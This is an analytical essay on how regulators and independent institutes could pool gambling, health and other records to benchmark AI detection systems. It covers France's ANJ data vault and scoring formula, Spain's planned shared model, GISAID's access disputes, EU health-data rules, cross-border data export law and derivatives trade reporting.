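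By 2021 GISAID held more than 700,000 coronavirus genomes from over 160 countries, according to Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration*. In November 2026 GISAID reported 22,655,610 submissions, including influenza, mpox and other viruses. This supports the claim that a private body can attract contributors across borders. But a gambling institute would face greater legal obstacles, because a virus sequence usually reveals much less about a person than a betting account does.

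### Disputes over GISAID's control

GISAID has had trouble with the organisation that ran its database and with people who used it. In 2009 the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which had built the database, disconnected it from GISAID's website over a contract dispute that went to court. Any institute that hires someone else to store its records could face the same problem unless the contract guarantees it a usable copy.

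GISAID's users complain mainly about access. In 2021 a dozen scientists told the journal *Science* about an opaque application process and unexplained interruptions. Some also described angry phone calls or threatening legal letters after disagreements over GISAID's ban on resharing. In 2023 the journal reported that GISAID had cut off researchers who criticised it. GISAID denied this but promised to improve its governance (South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*).

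The latest dispute concerns Nextstrain, a project that draws family trees of viruses to show how they are evolving. GISAID had supplied it with a regularly updated file of coronavirus genomes since early 2020. On 1 October 2025 GISAID stopped the updates, citing limited resources and a lack of downloads of regional data packages that Nextstrain prepared for GISAID's website. Bedford and Neher (2025), who lead the project, replied in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that the packages were a by-product and that the file's main purpose was to update the trees, which people still consulted every day. When they asked GISAID to check their account of events before publication, GISAID said it gave access only to "natural persons, not groups" (Nextstrain, 2025).

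GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and return the results. Bedford and Neher did not think this would work because they change the software continually, and they wanted to keep their own analyses clearly separate from other people's. That objection would matter less for an AI benchmark, where the purpose is to have someone other than the developer run the test.

GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) defends the decision to end this feed and three others. GISAID says one user had shared both the data and their login with people who had not accepted its terms. Another had created a way to anonymously download details of more than 17 million viruses. A third kept collecting data while leaving a public dashboard out of date for long periods, and GISAID's Compliance Board upheld the decision on appeal. GISAID also says Nextstrain's developer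 had accepted its offer in writing but never followed up. All four kept their ordinary access.

If GISAID's account is accurate, cutting off the first two users protected the promise that had persuaded laboratories to contribute. The case against Nextstrain is weaker, because GISAID accuses it of low downloads rather than misuse. Outsiders will find these decisions hard to judge, since GISAID wrote the rules and investigated the users, and its own board heard the appeal. GISAID's rules allow it to suspend a user temporarily without notice if it links their login to data leaving the platform.

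The feed was still off in February 2026, when Nextstrain and members of three other projects published a joint response (Bedford and Neher, 2026, *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*). Nextstrain's GISAID-based trees remained on hold indefinitely, but it continued to update other trees from open databases. GISAID's success in attracting contributors had made it harder to replace, because many countries submit mainly to GISAID and the open databases have less data from them.

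Governments are debating how much to rely on databases like this one. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 and are still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. In those talks, GISAID has defended user registration as a way to protect contributors and keep out falsified data. Civil-society groups want the WHO to set up its own database. In a letter published by Third World Network, they argue that existing databases are not accountable to member countries and can change how they operate at any time. The WHO's secretariat has declined to set one up, citing limited resources and possible disruption to open databases.

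### What an institute cannot require

Expertise and a reputation for discretion can bring competitors together, but they don't guarantee a complete dataset. Nissan contributed to the first PARTS effectiveness study and was still a partner in November 2025, yet its cars were missing from the data MITRE analysed for that month's study and for the August 2026 study. Neither study explains why. Kia had also joined but contributed to neither study.

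The same limit applies to the details within each record. PARTS is exploring data that cars transmit, which could eventually show whether a feature was on before a crash, but it depends on carmakers to volunteer that data. An institute that receives incomplete records can refuse them and have a smaller pool, or keep them and be unable to test some systems. A regulator with the right legal powers could order the operator to supply the missing details.

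## How regulators compel submission and what they do with the data

A regulator that can withdraw an operator's licence can compel it to share records. France has done this since it opened online betting to competition in 2010. Its gambling regulator, the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ), now scores the customers of every licensed site with an algorithm it built from those records. Governments impose similar duties on derivatives traders and, more recently, on some AI developers, but the French data comes closest to what a gambling benchmark would need.

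### From a legal duty to usable records

The French law of 12 May 2010 requires online gambling operators to archive their exchanges with players on hardware in mainland France and to give the regulator access. Officials call the archive the *coffre-fort*, or vault. It records deposits, withdrawals, bets, winnings, self-exclusions and changes to the limits players set for themselves.

Parliament later authorised ANJ's predecessor, ARJEL, to use the data for prevention, according to *Jeux en ligne*, a page from the French gambling helpline Joueurs Info Service. Since 2019 the law has also required operators to identify people whose gambling is excessive or pathological and help them moderate it. ANJ can use the vault to check whether operators comply.

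The regulator also has to specify how operators record each event. When a French customer changes a sports bet, the operator sends the vault a cancellation and then a new bet. ANJ counts the original and new bets as two rather than one, because it wants to measure every gambling action.

Operators send data to the vault continuously, so ANJ, unlike the American crash-reporting order, doesn't depend on companies to notice an event and report it. Operators also can't choose which customers to include. In January 2026 France had 17 licensed online operators, and ANJ also receives data on customers who hold accounts with the two monopolies, the lottery company FDJ and the horse-betting company PMU. An evaluator measuring how well a system works on the licensed French market therefore doesn't have to allow for missing operators.

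Each operator must have its archive certified within six months of starting to use it, and must pass a wider technical certification every year. Some errors still get through. ANJ's *Décision n°2026-118 du 19 mai 2026* (2026), which sets out the algorithm, explains that the regulator averages two estimates of a player's losses to guard against occasional data problems. If the money entering and leaving an account implies a loss of €1,000, and the bets and winnings imply €800, ANJ uses €900. ANJ also left out some indicators of time spent playing poker because they are difficult to calculate from the archive.

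An operator that breaks the rules can lose its licence or be fined up to 5% of its turnover from the licensed activity, or 10% for a repeated breach. In July 2025 ANJ's sanctions commission fined one operator €75,000 for failures in archiving data and making it available. ANJ's annual report for 2025 also records an €800,000 fine that March for faults in another operator's self-exclusion system. Fines depend on the company and the breach, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable, but they illustrate how an operator could benefit from keeping bad records. It would rather pay €75,000 for bad records than €800,000 for a failure that good records would expose. To remove that incentive, the expected penalty for missing data has to be higher than the expected penalty for whatever the data would reveal.

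ANJ also uses operators' data for several other jobs, which spreads the cost of collecting it. In 2025 it ran 49 checks for sports bodies to find athletes, referees and others who had accounts and might be betting on their own sport. It also monitors betting for signs of match-fixing. In 2024 it told the police about suspicious tennis matches, which contributed to an investigation that led to 14 arrests in four countries. ANJ has 80 posts for all this work, including its work on the algorithm.

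### How the algorithm scores a player

ANJ began developing the algorithm in 2024, consulted operators in 2025 and adopted the formula on 19 May 2026. The formula uses six months of records and combines 23 indicators into five scores, each from roughly 0 to 100.

| Score | Weight | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial activity ($F$) | 10 | Frequent deposits, bursts of deposits, heavy losses, cancelled withdrawals |
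| Frequency ($Q$) | 1 | Playing on most days and at many different hours |
| Gambling activity ($A$) | 1 | Many bets, sudden increases, several types of gambling |
| Use of limits ($M$) | 1 | Raising one's own limits, especially after reaching them |
| Account management ($C$) | 3 | Self-exclusions in the period or the three years before it, several accounts |

The total is

$$\text{score}=\frac{10F+Q+A+M+3C}{10}$$

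and ANJ classes a player as excessive at a threshold of 24. Someone with a financial score of 20, 15 each for frequency and activity, 10 for limits and 0 for account management would land exactly on it, and 20 of the 24 points would come from the financial score.

The largest part of the financial score is usually

$$\sqrt{n+2c+3l}$$

where $n$ is the number of deposits, $c$ measures how often the player made three deposits within 24 hours, and $l$ is the player's total loss divided by their average deposit. ANJ divides by the average deposit because it doesn't know what players can afford. Suppose a customer deposits €20 a hundred times in six months and loses €1,600. The loss equals 80 deposits, and if $c$ is 40, this part of the score is about 20.

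If the same customer had deposited €100 twenty times, with no bursts, and lost the same €1,600, the score would be about 8. An operator could therefore lower its customers' scores by encouraging larger, less frequent deposits, even if the customers lost just as much. Publishing the formula lets outsiders reproduce and criticise it, but also shows operators how to lower scores in this way.

The formula also limits which labels an evaluator could use to test the algorithm. A single 90-day self-exclusion during the six months adds 7.8 points, almost a third of the threshold. If a benchmark used self-exclusion as its label, the algorithm's input would include part of the answer unless the records stopped before the exclusion. Other countries couldn't simply copy the formula either. For example, cancelled withdrawals raise the French score, but British sites aren't allowed to offer them.

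ANJ validated the algorithm against the PGSI, a questionnaire on problem gambling. In summer 2025, 1,244 online gamblers completed the questionnaire, and ANJ compared their answers with the scores it had calculated from their accounts. A committee of four researchers supervised the work. ANJ reports that the algorithm performs well at finding players at moderate to high risk, gives stable results across lottery, sports betting, horse betting and poker, and is fair across sex, age, education and occupation.

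The decision's annex gives no sensitivity, specificity or precision, and leaves the validation results for separate publication. The sample size also limits what ANJ can conclude about particular groups. If a fifth of the respondents were true cases, there would be about 249 of them, just enough to measure a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 5 percentage points. If those cases were split equally between the four types of gambling, the margin for each type would be about 10 points.

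ANJ also used the exercise to improve the algorithm's settings, and its description of the work doesn't mention a separate group of players reserved for a final test. If it tuned and tested the algorithm on the same people, the results probably overstate how well it works. An earlier French study matched PGSI answers from 9,306 players to a year of their account records, and its models reached an AUC of about 0.83 for identifying people who scored 5 or more. This suggests that French account data can support a useful detection system, but the study didn't test ANJ's algorithm.

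### Why 89,000 out of 600,000 is not a sensitivity

ANJ (2026) announced in May that the algorithm had flagged 600,000 players in the second half of 2025, or 8.7% of those registered. It considered 300,000 of them clear cases. Operators identified 89,000 excessive gamblers in 2025, up from 31,000 in 2024.

Dividing 89,000 by 600,000 gives 15%, but this isn't the operators' sensitivity, because sensitivity counts only true cases and the 600,000 are an algorithm's output. Some of those people don't have a gambling problem, and the algorithm will have missed others who do. The operators' 89,000 also include some false alarms. The table shows how much these errors matter under two sets of assumptions, neither of which comes from ANJ.

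| | Algorithm flags too many people | Algorithm flags too few |
|---|---|---|
| Its precision | 30% | 80% |
| Its sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| True cases on the market | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| True cases among the operators' 89,000, at 80% precision | 71,200 | 71,200 |
| Operators' sensitivity | 36% | 9% |

The two totals also cover different periods. Both may count some people more than once, because each operator sees only its own customers and the algorithm scores a person separately at each one. ANJ warns that the tool isn't meant to measure the exact number of problem gamblers.

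Even if all 89,000 were among the 300,000 clear cases, operators would have missed 211,000 people whom ANJ considers impossible to overlook, assuming the totals count people in the same way. ANJ wants operators to find the clear cases soon and to work towards the full 600,000. Operators may use the algorithm or keep their own systems, but from 2027 ANJ will be able to compare the number of players they report with the number it flags.

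ANJ also found that the flagged players generated €1.2 billion, or 60% of operators' revenue after winnings, which helps to explain why operators might be slow to intervene. But the algorithm gives most weight to financial activity, including players' losses, which are operators' revenue. The players it flags would therefore account for a large share of revenue even if it were poor at recognising harm.

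The flags can also show which products attract these players. Tupikova (2026) reports in *ANJ Finds Bettors It Flags as Excessive Place Up to 89%* that flagged players place up to 89% of their stakes on the results of halves, quarters and sets. A regulator could use such a finding to restrict a type of bet. A single operator would see only the bets placed with it.

### One model for every Spanish operator

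Spain plans to go further and make its regulator's system compulsory. A 2023 royal decree lets operators choose their own criteria for spotting risky gambling, but also requires the regulator, the DGOJ, to create a detection mechanism that they must all use. Mikel Arana, who heads the DGOJ, justified this in an interview in ANJ's annual report by noting that almost two-thirds of Spanish operators classify fewer than 1% of their players as at risk, while six classify more than 4%. Their customers may differ, but a person's protection probably also depends on which site they use.

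The DGOJ had access to 506 medical diagnoses through a hospital and two associations of recovering gamblers. All the patients had received treatment, and their online gambling was already in the regulator's database, which records deposits, withdrawals, bets and winnings every day. A diagnosis is stronger evidence of a gambling problem than a questionnaire that someone may have clicked through. But many people with a gambling problem never seek treatment, and a model trained on treated patients may be worse at recognising them. There are also few cases for testing. If the DGOJ set aside 30% of them, it would have about 152, enough to measure a sensitivity of 0.80 to within about 6 percentage points.

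The Spanish mechanism was still under development in May 2026. Until the DGOJ sets the terms for using it, operators continue to rely on their own systems.

A single model would treat the same behaviour the same way everywhere, so a customer couldn't escape attention by moving to a more lenient site. But every operator would also make the same mistakes. Suppose a gambler has accounts with three operators, and each operator's system has a 70% chance of detecting a problem. If the systems err independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 97%. If all three use the same model and it always gives the same answer at each site, the chance is only 70%, because a problem missed at one site is missed at all three.

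But that argument assumes the separate systems are fairly good. If each has a 10% chance of detecting a case, the chance that at least one does is 27%, and a shared model that detects 70% of cases is much better. Given how few players most Spanish operators flag, a common minimum looks worthwhile. Operators could run their own systems alongside it and act on a warning from either. That would preserve some variety, and disagreements between the systems would help the DGOJ find the shared model's mistakes.

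### Dutch and Massachusetts records

The Netherlands has required online gambling operators to keep a control database since its legal market opened in October 2021. The database identifies players by pseudonyms, and the regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, can inspect it remotely to supervise operators and follow the market. In May 2026, ANJ listed the Netherlands among the countries working on a detection algorithm.

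Massachusetts collects gambling data for research. Its 2011 casino law gives researchers access to anonymised records from loyalty cards and player-tracking software. The state's gambling regulator has since set up the Massachusetts Open Data Exchange, through which researchers can apply for datasets, including data from studies the regulator has funded.

Removing players' identities makes the data harder to use for testing AI. Researchers can't send players a questionnaire or match one person's records across casinos, so they have no direct label for harm. The regulator could provide such labels by inviting players to answer a questionnaire before it removes their names, then attaching their answers to the anonymous records. Loyalty card data also leaves out anyone who plays without a card.

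Neither scheme has yet produced a benchmark for detection systems. The Dutch regulator has detailed records but uses them mainly for its own work. Massachusetts has a legal duty to share its records, but they lack the necessary labels. A benchmark needs detailed records, a legal duty to share them, and someone to run the tests.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, which entered into force in March 2025, requires holders of health data across the bloc to make it available for research and certain other purposes. It expressly allows the data to be used to test AI. The regulation applies to hospitals, other care providers, public bodies, health researchers and companies that make health products, but generally exempts individuals and very small businesses. The data includes patient records, insurance claims, disease registries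 and information from medical devices.

The data may be used to train, test and evaluate algorithms, including AI systems, as part of health research. A company with software that detects tumours in scans could therefore apply to test it on images from hospitals that had never agreed to work with the company. Nobody may use the data to set insurance premiums, advertise to the people it describes or make decisions that harm them.

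Each member state must have at least one health data access body, which decides whether to grant applicants a permit. The body normally has three months to decide, and data holders normally have three months to supply the data it requests. Approved users work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computing facility from which they can take only anonymous results. They get pseudonymised records only if anonymous ones would not serve their purpose. Patients can opt out. A company cannot withhold data simply because it contains trade secrets, but the access body must protect those secrets and can refuse access if it cannot do so adequately.

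A data holder that fails to comply can face a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a holder repeatedly obstructs an access body, the body can also bar it for up to five years from applying for other people's data. This combines two rules from the ten-operator example, a penalty for staying out and a restriction on using the pool without contributing.

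Most of these rules on research use apply from March 2029. The rules for some categories of data, including genetic and clinical trial data, apply from March 2031. It is therefore too early to tell from this system whether compelling submission works across 27 countries.

Even once the regulation applies, it will provide access to data but not a ready-made test. Two companies could test their tumour detectors on different hospitals' data, with different labels, and publish scores that nobody can compare. A developer might also train its system on the same images it later uses for testing. An access body or research institute would still have to choose a common task, keep a hidden test set and run every system on it. The regulation generally wouldn't cover betting operators, because they don't work in health care, but it would cover hospital records of gambling treatment.

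### Gamblers outside the licensed market

A mandate only produces data from operators that obey it. France bans online casino games, so the vault contains no record of the people who play them on illegal sites. Asterès' *Réguler le marché illégal des casinos en ligne* (2024), a study for the French operators' trade association, estimates that illegal online casinos have at least as many players as the legal online market. The association, which wants France to legalise and regulate these casinos, has cited 5.4 million players on the illegal market and 3.5 million on the regulated one. Addictions France (2025), a health charity that opposes legalisation, disputes these figures.

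Whatever the true number, the gap can mislead an evaluator. If an operator limits a customer's bets and the customer moves to an illegal casino, the vault shows the same drop in gambling as it would for someone who had recovered. An algorithm that triggered strict limits could therefore seem to reduce gambling when it had only moved it to illegal casinos. The regulator would need surveys, bank records or interviews to tell the difference.

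Compulsory datasets lack records from illegal sites, which limits what they can be said to represent. A trust or institute would find those records no easier to get, so the gap is not much of an argument for a voluntary dataset unless the cost of reporting drives operators out of the licensed market. For a company that already runs a vault, letting an outside body test AI on the contents should add little to that cost.

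### When test data becomes evidence

In July 2026 ANJ's sanctions commission fined an unnamed operator €500,000 for failing to identify and help people whose gambling was excessive or pathological. The case, *Affaire n° 2026/031* (2026), shows how a regulator can use archived records as evidence. Investigators scored all the operator's players for the six months to March 2024, using seven indicators rather than the formula ANJ later adopted, and then examined the 30 with the highest scores.

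The commission found that the operator had failed to put 29 of the 30 players in its highest risk category. It had not flagged six at all and had placed the other 23 too low. It had also failed to give 25 of the 29 adequate help, and some had received only automatic emails. The 29 players lost €683,355 in total. While the operator was supposed to be protecting such customers, it gave 24 of the 30 players bonuses and gifts worth €43,966.

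The operator argued that French law did not define excessive gambling and that ANJ had misused its indicators, for instance by counting changed bets. The commission rejected both arguments. It also accepted that ANJ could consider self-exclusions from before the period it was investigating.

But the commission disagreed with ANJ's claim that the 30 cases revealed a structural failure. The investigators had picked the most extreme players and had not compared them with other high-scoring players, or with the 5,135 whom the operator said it had identified and helped. A random sample of high-scoring players would have been better evidence about the system as a whole. The result also depends on what counts as detection, since the operator detected at least 23 of the 30 if any risk flag is enough, but at most one if only the highest category counts.

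The operator's own statistics had a similar weakness. The operator said the 29 players' net losses fell by an average of 28% in the 90 days after it took action. But people whom investigators select for extreme gambling are likely to gamble less later, even without help, because some were at a temporary peak. A comparison group would have shown how much of the fall was due to the operator's action.

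A case like this would give operators in a voluntary pool good reason to leave, but French operators can't leave without giving up their licences. The punishment may also have helped other customers, because the operator said it had since improved its algorithm and identified more than 30,000 players. A regulator that had promised never to act on evaluation data might have had to ignore the 29 people it found.

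However, operators now have an incentive to satisfy the regulator's measure instead of finding the people most in need. ANJ can see the raw bets and deposits, so hiding a customer is difficult, but an operator can flag thousands of people to improve its total and send most of them only an email. The regulator could reduce this incentive by checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged players, and by judging each operator on what it did for the players it flagged as well as how many it reported.

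### A regulator judging its own system

ANJ designed the algorithm, led its validation and can now use it to judge operators. The scientific committee provides some outside scrutiny, and its members have published research on detecting gambling problems. But one of them, Jean-Michel Costes, also sits on the nine-member board that runs ANJ and adopted the formula.

More seriously, using a regulator's algorithm as the benchmark can make a better system look worse. Suppose an operator has 100 customers who are true cases. ANJ's algorithm flags 100 people, of whom 60 are true cases. The operator's own system flags 80 people, all true cases, including 50 of the 60 that ANJ found. Its sensitivity is 80%, compared with 60% for ANJ's algorithm. But if the regulator treats its own list as the correct answer, the operator seems to have found only 50 of 100 cases and raised 30 false alarms. The operator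 could get a perfect score by replacing its system with the regulator's less accurate one.

France avoids part of this problem by leaving the algorithm optional and describing it as a benchmark for the number of players an operator should find. Spain will face it more directly, because the DGOJ will be responsible for a model that operators must use. If the model misses someone, the operator can say it followed the rules, and the regulator may be reluctant to admit its rules were at fault.

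An independent institute could test the regulator's algorithm and the operators' systems on the same players, using questionnaire answers as the labels. ANJ could supply the data because it can match a volunteer's answers to their records at every licensed operator. The institute would need to recruit new volunteers, since ANJ has already used the 1,244 from 2025 to adjust its algorithm.

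## Which laws stop data and regulators at the border

Export laws apply to the operators that send records, so they may bar every operator from sending a dataset that a neutral institute is free to accept. Ghaharian and colleagues' claim that borders do not constrain such an institute is therefore true only of what it may accept, as with GISAID's collection of virus genomes.

### Who may receive, send or demand the records

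Suppose an institute in Singapore asks a Spanish betting operator for pseudonymised customer accounts. Singapore's privacy law governs how the institute looks after the records but does not stop it from accepting them. The operator has to comply with the GDPR's export rules, which apply even if the institute is neutral. Breaking them can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

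An institute also has a home country, even if it has "international" in its name. The benchmark proposal by Ghaharian and colleagues has eight authors, four of whom belong to the International Gaming Institute. That institute is part of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, so American law would apply to any data pool it held.

Spain's gambling regulator could order the operator to hand over the same accounts because the operator holds a Spanish licence, but Singapore's regulator could not. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order does not by itself justify exporting personal data. A 1968 French law makes it an offence to give foreign authorities commercial information as evidence except through treaty channels. China forbids companies from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without government approval. ANJ, France's gambling regulator,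 avoids such conflicts in its own market by requiring operators to keep their archives in France.

### Exporting 50,000 patient records

Suppose a hospital group wants to send the Singapore institute the records of 50,000 patients. Each record contains a scan and a diagnosis, with a code in place of the patient's name.

If the hospitals are in the EU, the GDPR applies to the export of even one patient's record. The group first needs a legal basis for using health data in this way, and then a ground for exporting it. The simplest ground is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that the destination protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Switzerland has one, but Singapore does not.

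Without an adequacy decision, the group can sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses, which bind the institute to EU-style protections and give patients rights against it. Since a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the group must also check whether Singapore's authorities could obtain the records in ways that would override the contract's protections. The group could instead rely on an exception, such as each patient's explicit consent, but EU privacy regulators interpret the exceptions narrowly.

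Moving the institute to Boston might not help. The Commission's 2023 adequacy decision for the United States covers only organisations that join the Data Privacy Framework. Most universities and non-profit institutes cannot join, because members must be under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation.

American hospitals face a different kind of rule, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which took effect on 8 April 2025. Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule* compares it to an export control. The rule lists six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also restricts dealings with "covered persons", who include people living mainly in those countries and companies at least half owned from them.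 Health data fall under the rule when they cover more than 10,000 people. Replacing names with codes does not exempt the data, because the rule also covers pseudonymised, anonymised and encrypted data.

Singapore is not on the list, so the hospitals could send all 50,000 records there. But if they sell or license the records to the institute, they must require it to promise not to sell or license them to a country of concern or a covered person. They must also report any breach of that promise they learn of. A researcher who lives in Shanghai and logs in to the institute's computers could be a covered person.

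The rule covers commercial dealings, so it generally doesn't apply to research collaborations in which nobody pays or gives anything in return. It also exempts federally funded research. A pooling body that gives contributors private reports on their own performance, as PARTS does for carmakers, should check whether those reports count as something in return.

Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, an organisation must pass a government security assessment once it has exported sensitive personal data on 10,000 or more people since 1 January of the current year. This would apply to hospitals, because medical records are sensitive and still count as personal data when pseudonymised. Below 10,000 people, hospitals could instead file a standard contract with the authorities or obtain a certificate from an approved body. For ordinary personal data, these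 lighter procedures start at 100,000 people and the security assessment at 1 million. Stricter rules apply to operators of critical infrastructure and to "important data", which the authorities define by the harm its misuse could do to the country. Mainland China licenses no online betting companies, so its rules matter more for pooling medical or vehicle data than betting data.

The table shows how the American and Chinese limits apply to different kinds of records on 50,000 people. Under the American rule, a dataset that combines several kinds of data is subject to the lowest of their limits.

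| Content of each record | US limit | Is 50,000 over it? | Chinese procedure for 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address and device identifier | 100,000 people | No | No assessment, contract filing or certificate |
| Diagnosis | 10,000 people | Yes | Security assessment |
| Card payments | 10,000 people | Yes | Security assessment, if the data counts as sensitive |
| Genome | 100 people | Yes | Security assessment, plus rules on human genetic resources |

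A smaller sample may be enough for a test. If 16% of the people are true cases, 9,000 records contain 1,440 of them, more than the 246 needed to estimate sensitivity. If only 1.4% are true cases, the same number of records contains 126, so the evaluator would have to include known cases deliberately. Training usually needs more records than testing, so the limits restrict it more. Sending the data in small batches does not avoid the limits, because the American rule adds up transfers to the same recipient over 12 months, and China counts everyone whose data the organisation has exported since the start of the year.

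The institute also has to keep track of each country's conditions after the records arrive. Suppose it holds 50,000 records from each of the three places, and a developer in Shenzhen wants its system tested. If the American hospitals licensed their records to the institute, the institute could not license the developer to examine them. But the developer could give the institute's staff a sealed copy of its system to run, and receive only the scores. That should keep the American records from the developer, provided the software cannot send data out.

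### When coded records are personal data for the recipient

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so a recipient that cannot identify anyone may fall outside it. The Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should be compensated. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share their data.

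The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient if the pseudonymisation effectively prevents that recipient from identifying people. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which transferred the data, still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty began when it collected their comments and knew who they were. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. The dispute arose under the privacy law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

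A betting operator that keeps the key to the codes therefore still holds personal data. It has to tell customers who will receive their records, even if the institute could never identify them. Whether the records are also personal data in the institute's hands depends on what it can find out. If it knows customers' names because it sends them a questionnaire, they clearly are. If it has only codes, a customer who deposited €37.50 at 21:14 on a particular Tuesday might still be recognisable to someone with that customer's bank statement. The institute would have a better case that the records are not personal data if it had no such outside data and no realistic or lawful way to get it.

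Under the Court's earlier rulings, data can become personal when its holder makes it available to someone who can identify the people in it. If the institute let a rival operator examine the accounts, that operator might recognise its own customers from their habits. The institute can avoid this by releasing only test scores.

The judgment did not settle whether the export rules apply when data is personal for the sender but not for a foreign recipient. A cautious operator would sign the standard clauses anyway, since it remains responsible for the data it sends.

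The Commission tried to write a version of the Court's approach into the GDPR in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. It proposed a new definition of personal data and a new Article 41a, which would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymisation takes data outside the GDPR for certain organisations. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, objected to both, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports. They preferred to clarify the definition through the EDPB's guidelines, and said that ensuring the law was applied consistently was their job, not the Commission's.

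The EU's governments largely took the same side. Their draft of 20 February 2026 removed the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). This disappointed supporters of the Commission's version, and Truth on the Market complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the governments were offering less reform while strengthening the EDPB. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, describes a September compromise that kept the general definition but stated that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

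White reports that the position governments agreed in October also keeps the definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament has not agreed its own position, so the wording of the GDPR has not changed.

### What immunity would and would not solve

An institute could try to escape national laws by becoming an international organisation, which governments create by treaty or a similar agreement. Such organisations usually have immunity from national courts, and the host country's authorities may not search their archives. But the GDPR's export rules cover transfers to international organisations just as they cover transfers to foreign countries.

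The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, has its headquarters in Lyon. A hospital across the city that sent it patient records would have to satisfy the export rules, even though the records never left France. Large studies face the same problem. One is EPIC, which IARC coordinates and which recruited about 520,000 people in ten European countries, mostly in the 1990s, to study how diet and other factors affect cancer.

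Hospitals and research centres cannot easily use the standard clauses with IARC. The clauses require the recipient to accept the authority of an EU privacy regulator and an EU country's courts, so IARC might have to give up its immunity. Public bodies can negotiate a special arrangement instead, but if it is not legally binding, a privacy regulator has to approve it. Asking everyone for new consent would be slow in a study that began decades ago, and people who did not reply would drop out of the data.

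National research agencies can face the same difficulty. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, Finland's public health institute stopped sending data from a long-running diabetes study to the US National Institutes of Health, because the American agency could not accept the terms that the Finnish institute thought the law required.

In July 2025 the Commission adopted its first adequacy decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation. EU organisations can now send it personal data without standard clauses. It is based in Munich and includes every EU country and a dozen others, but is not part of the EU. It has its own privacy rules similar to the EU's, a board that hears complaints and a route to arbitration. The decision applies only to this organisation, not to IARC, but it shows that an international body can keep its immunity and still meet the EU's standard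 if it builds its own system of oversight and redress.

Immunity would help most with operators' fear that a court or regulator might seize the pooled records. The ANJ investigators whose case led to the €500,000 fine could not have forced an immune institute to hand over its copy of the operator's accounts. But the operator's own regulator could still demand the originals from the operator.

Immunity would not exempt the operator from export law or give the institute power to demand records. It would also make it harder for customers to sue if the institute leaked their data. Few institutes could obtain immunity anyway, because governments have to grant it.

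### How derivatives records ended up in separate databases

Governments have made one determined attempt to collect compulsory records from many countries in a form that regulators could combine. The records covered derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Banks negotiate many of them privately, or "over the counter". When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators could not see who owed what to whom. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, agreed that firms should report all over-the-counter contracts to databases called trade repositories.

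By 2014, 25 repositories were operating or planned in 11 jurisdictions, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2014), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. The FSB compared three ways of combining their data into a global picture. A central database could hold a copy of every record, a central system could draw on records that stayed in the local repositories, or each authority could collect raw data from the repositories and combine it itself. The FSB strongly preferred the two central options, but only the third was available, and it met only part of the authorities' needs.

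#### Laws that hid one side of a trade

A bank often has to report trades with a client in another country, where the law may protect the client's identity. The FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) found that such barriers were widespread when firms reported under foreign rules. Some laws prohibited naming the client, while others prohibited reporting anything about the trade. In many cases a firm could report in full if the client or a local authority consented. Otherwise it might "mask" the trade by omitting the client's identity, if the regulator receiving the report allowed it.

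Regulators also struggled to see records that firms had already reported abroad. Few countries had a working system for giving foreign authorities direct access. Many allowed indirect access, in which a regulator asks its counterpart in that country for the data, but the FSB found no effective example of this.

In the United States, a foreign authority first had to promise to cover the costs if sharing the data led to a lawsuit. All of Canada's repositories were in the United States, so the same condition applied when they released information on trades that did not have to be reported in Canada. Under EU law, a country with its own repositories needed an international agreement and one with the EU's securities regulator before it could have direct access to European repositories, and no country ever sought access on those terms.

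#### Trades without a common name

Legal access would not have been enough, because repositories recorded the same trade in different ways. Suppose a London bank and a New York bank agree a $100 million contract, and each reports it to a local repository. Adding the two databases together would show $200 million. A regulator can remove the duplicate only if both reports carry the same transaction code. It also needs a common code for each company, because one bank may otherwise appear under several names. To add similar contracts together, it needs a common code for each type of contract.

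The fix was to introduce three international identifiers: the Legal Entity Identifier for companies, the Unique Transaction Identifier for trades and the Unique Product Identifier for types of contract. The FSB considered this work critical however governments chose to combine the data. But it wanted work on a global system, including studies of its legal basis, governance and cost, to begin before the identifiers were ready, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014).

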